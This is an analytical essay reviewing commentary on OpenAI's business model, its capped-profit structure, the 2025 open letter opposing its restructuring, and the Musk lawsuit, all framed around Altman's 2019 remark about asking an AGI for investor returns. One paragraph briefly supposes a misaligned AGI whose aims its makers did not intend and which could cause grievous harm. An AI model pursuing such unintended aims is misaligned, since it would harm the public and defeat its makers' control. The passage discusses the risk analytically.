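Merchant opens the AI Now report of December 2024 with the exchange between Altman and Loizos. He concludes that OpenAI "had no business model at all" before it released ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, and that its leaders believed AGI would solve the problem. Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant what he said. His dates are slightly off, since OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, but his claim about the business model is correct for May 2019.

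Merchant attributes investors' patience to a decade of very low interest rates, during which they had got used to backing companies such as Uber and WeWork that promised enormous scale and lost money every year. This can only be part of the explanation, because by Merchant's own account the Federal Reserve began raising rates in December 2015, more than three years before Altman spoke. Investors' habits may well have outlasted the low rates, however.

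He is more persuasive about how talk of AGI helped the company. It drew in investors, helped sell software to businesses and attracted staff, and could do so whether or not Altman believed it. In *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), a Chicago Booth Review podcast transcript, Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA, tells a story that supports the point about staff. When OpenAI was starting out, Greg Brockman reportedly offered ten AI researchers jobs for well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted because they were worried about how AI would be developed.

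Levine makes the same objection as a joke. In his October 2025 column, he put Altman's answer under the heading "Revenue model". OpenAI was then apparently getting into advertising, pornography and affiliate links, which pay a website a commission when a visitor buys something. Levine joked that a language model trained on the internet would come up with exactly that. The joke takes the plan literally and assumes the machine picked the products. People at OpenAI picked them, and Altman had promised to consult an AGI, not a chatbot. But Levine also has a serious point, because people can think of advertising without a superintelligence.

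The best early defence, Irpan's *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, predates the remark. He wrote it on March 12, 2019, the day after OpenAI announced its new structure, but did not share it widely until later. He argued that OpenAI's behaviour made sense for people who thought AGI might arrive fairly soon, through a lot of computing power and a few new insights. They would need money for hardware and staff, investors would need a reason to provide it, and the cap on returns and the nonprofit board would be there to protect the original mission. If AGI didn't come soon, investors would lose their money and the world would get some interesting research. Irpan had little sympathy for the investors, since venture capitalists are supposed to know the risks.

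Irpan thought OpenAI's critics understood this argument but doubted that OpenAI believed it. They took it for "a front to hide their true goal of staying financially solvent". Merchant, five years later, grants that the belief was real. Irpan's defence doesn't answer him, because a company can sincerely expect AGI and still have no way to pay its bills until it arrives.

The belief also has to be fairly strong for the investment to make financial sense. Irpan had put the chance of AGI at 10% by 2045, and had moved the date up to 2035 by the time he published the post. If OpenAI had a one in ten chance of being the company that built it, an investor's chance of success would be 1%. With returns capped at 100 times the investment, that would only break even, after a wait of perhaps fifteen years. Anyone who invested for profit must have been more optimistic than Irpan about AGI or about OpenAI,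 or have expected the company to make money some other way.

OpenAI did find customers without asking an AGI how to make a return, and by July 2024 it had billions in revenue. Zitron argued that month, in *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, that the company still could not last more than about two years unless it raised more money than any start-up in history, drastically cut the cost of its models and found uses for them that nobody had yet thought possible. He estimated that it needed revenue of more than $10 billion a year, and doubted that its technology could replace enough workers to bring that in. His argument rests on OpenAI's costs and does not depend on Altman's remarks.

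The two years ended in July 2026 with OpenAI still in business. Zitron had guessed that it would need $20 billion over that period "to even stay in the game", and it raised six times as much in a single round in early 2026. He had also seen "no signs" that models of this type could do significantly more than they did in 2024, but later models did. He was more accurate about costs. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion and exceeded the level he thought it needed, yet the company lost far more than the $5 billion he had expected it to lose in 2024. Investors covered the losses, and Zitron's main mistake was to underestimate how long they would do so.

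Altman and Zitron both think OpenAI depends on investors who will pay for years while they wait for better technology. Altman told students at Stanford in 2024 that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million a year or $50 billion, "as long as we can figure out a way to pay the bills", according to Fortune (2024). Zitron's whole argument is about whether OpenAI can find a way to pay them.

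Zitron also asked how a venture capital firm such as Sequoia could get paid, except by finding another investor who wanted the stock. In late 2025 Altman gave more or less that answer to Brad Gerstner, a podcast host and OpenAI investor who had asked how the company could afford its spending commitments. Futurism's *Do You Know Who I Am?* reports that Altman said, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." That may have been a fair reply to Gerstner, who could sell at a profit, but the buyer would still need a way to get paid.

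The Reuters columnist Jonathan Guilford (2025) partly defends the spending. He thinks Altman's plan to burn hundreds of billions of dollars "stretches financial plausibility" but has "a certain crazed logic", because there is no substitute for scale. Irpan described similar reasoning in 2019, and it has the same weakness. Scale improves the models, but OpenAI still has to earn more from them than they cost.

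### Who should own the proceeds?

The light cone remark was used most prominently in Not for Private Gain, an April 2025 open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI was then planning to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The letter opens its section on what OpenAI means by AGI with the remark, giving the wrong year, and follows it with other statements from the company's leaders, who had talked of "close to infinite wealth".

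The signatories argued that OpenAI's own leaders expected AGI to be worth more than any existing company and possibly very dangerous. The leaders had therefore chosen a structure in which a charity with a legal duty to the public controlled the technology and kept most of the profits. The new plan would hand control to a company whose directors must consider shareholders' financial interests. The signatories argued that no price could make up for this, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy comparable influence over AGI anywhere else. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety nonprofit selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

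Altman's remark supports the signatories' case for capping investors' returns much better than their case for nonprofit control. He said that one group of investors should not have all future value, which is a reason for a cap. He did not say in that passage who should decide how OpenAI builds AGI or when it is safe to release. For nonprofit control, the signatories had better evidence in OpenAI's articles of incorporation and in Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, when he listed nonprofit control and "binding legal commitments" on profit among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. They asked what had changed by September 2024. Their argument does not depend on the plan to ask an AGI for a return. It requires only that AGI might be extremely valuable or dangerous, and OpenAI had said both.

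The letter's signatories included three Nobel laureates (the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and ten former OpenAI employees. According to Fortune, they also sent the letter to the nonprofit's board. They wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI answer a list of questions, including a request for every internal estimate of the profits above the cap. They also wanted the attorneys general to block the plan, keep the caps, and remove any director who had compromised the board's decision. They argued that AGI, if OpenAI built it, should belong to the nonprofit or a similar body.

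OpenAI had already given its main reply in a court filing, which the letter quotes. It argued that every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares, and that its own unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and skilled staff. Some recent investors had negotiated the right to take their money back with interest if OpenAI did not simplify that structure. When twelve former employees asked to support Elon Musk's lawsuit that month, the company told Fortune (2025) that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same corporate form as Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

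The signatories replied that OpenAI's competitors were not charities, and that OpenAI had accepted a competitive disadvantage on purpose. They argued that helping OpenAI win would serve its mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI building AGI than someone else, and they found that hard to believe given its recent record on safety testing. They also pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why removing the caps required ending nonprofit control. In May 2025 OpenAI removed the caps but kept nonprofit control, which showed that they were right on this point, though it was not the outcome they wanted.

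### Reactions to the end of the caps

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist whose article Advisor Perspectives republished, saw nothing wrong with a company pursuing profit but found it distasteful to do so "under the guise of being a nonprofit". She expected investors to press OpenAI to release its systems faster and with less care. She cited an $8 million investment in Snap that grew to $2 billion, a 250-fold return, as an example of what venture capitalists hope for. A cap of 100 times the investment can therefore limit returns even from an ordinary company, though very rarely. Olson writes as though that cap applied to every investor, which it did not.

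The economist Luigi Zingales, who signed the open letter, argued on the Chicago Booth Review podcast that a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity costs investors money only when something would be profitable for them and bad for everyone else. The board should have the last word in exactly those cases, he argued, so investors' objections to its control give the public a reason to keep it. This is a little too simple, because an investor could reasonably object to a board for being erratic rather than for protecting the public. OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days.

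Zingales's co-host, the journalist Bethany McLean, offered a defence of OpenAI that she suspected was too generous. She suggested that when its founders promised to share the proceeds, they believed they were far ahead and could set the moral terms. By 2025 they had lost that lead, and if OpenAI shut down on principle, others would build AGI anyway. Becoming a more ordinary company might at least preserve some of its influence. Zingales answered that OpenAI's Charter already covered this situation, with a promise to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first.

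Altman defended the change in similar terms at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had removed the caps only after its leaders changed their minds about what it needed to stay competitive. He added that he did not believe he could have got "much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit" any other way. This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the charity got nothing, but a weaker one to the concern Altman raised in 2019 about a company worth vastly more than OpenAI is today.

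Neither of the 2019 remarks appears in the Daily Journal account of his testimony. Musk's lawyers relied on the terms OpenAI had sent to early investors, which included the caps and the advice to treat an investment like a donation. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

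### Would an AGI pay the investors?

Altman said OpenAI would ask its AGI to find investors a return, but the investors had no right to ask it themselves. He told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, and that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity. Levine turned this arrangement into a story in November 2023, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. In it, OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, and the board sends the investors "a check for their capped return" and says goodbye. The investors wail but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to these terms.

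In Levine's story, OpenAI keeps its soft promise and pays its investors, who are disappointed because they had hoped for more than the cap. A worse possibility is a "misaligned" AGI, one with aims its makers did not intend, which OpenAI has warned "could cause grievous harm to the world". The warning undercuts a literal reading of Altman's plan, because OpenAI could not count on such a machine for a useful answer. Irpan thought that companies seeking a profit could still take dangers of this kind seriously, since "you can't make money if you're dead". They would still need a way to solve the problem, and he conceded that the pursuit of profit makes it harder for companies to coordinate.

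Altman himself has questioned whether a return would be worth having. In February 2023 he said he could imagine ways that AGI "breaks capitalism" if it "really truly fully happens", according to Fortune (2023). Chan Loui quotes him as saying that after AGI "money probably won't matter". Capitalism also ends in Levine's story, and nobody needs Microsoft products. If that is right, OpenAI could keep its promise with a return that its investors no longer want.

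The investors who reportedly pressed OpenAI to remove the caps presumably thought money might still buy something. This doesn't show that they thought Altman was wrong, because an investor who believed AGI would probably make money worthless would still want the best possible terms in case it didn't.

If money became obsolete, the open letter's argument about ownership would hold up better than the soft promise, because ownership would still give the nonprofit powers that mattered. The signatories wanted it to own AGI itself as well as the profits above the cap, so that it could offer people subsidised access or even transfer control to a government.

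The light cone remark also depends on the premise that one company could capture so much value. Zitron argued in 2024 that this premise was already failing, because companies were training similar models on much the same data, Anthropic was undercutting OpenAI's cheapest model, and ChatGPT's biggest advantage was its brand. Such competition makes a monopoly on all future value look unlikely, though it is weak evidence of what would happen if one company reached AGI well before the others.

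In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. OpenAI had replaced its capped returns with ordinary stock ten months earlier.
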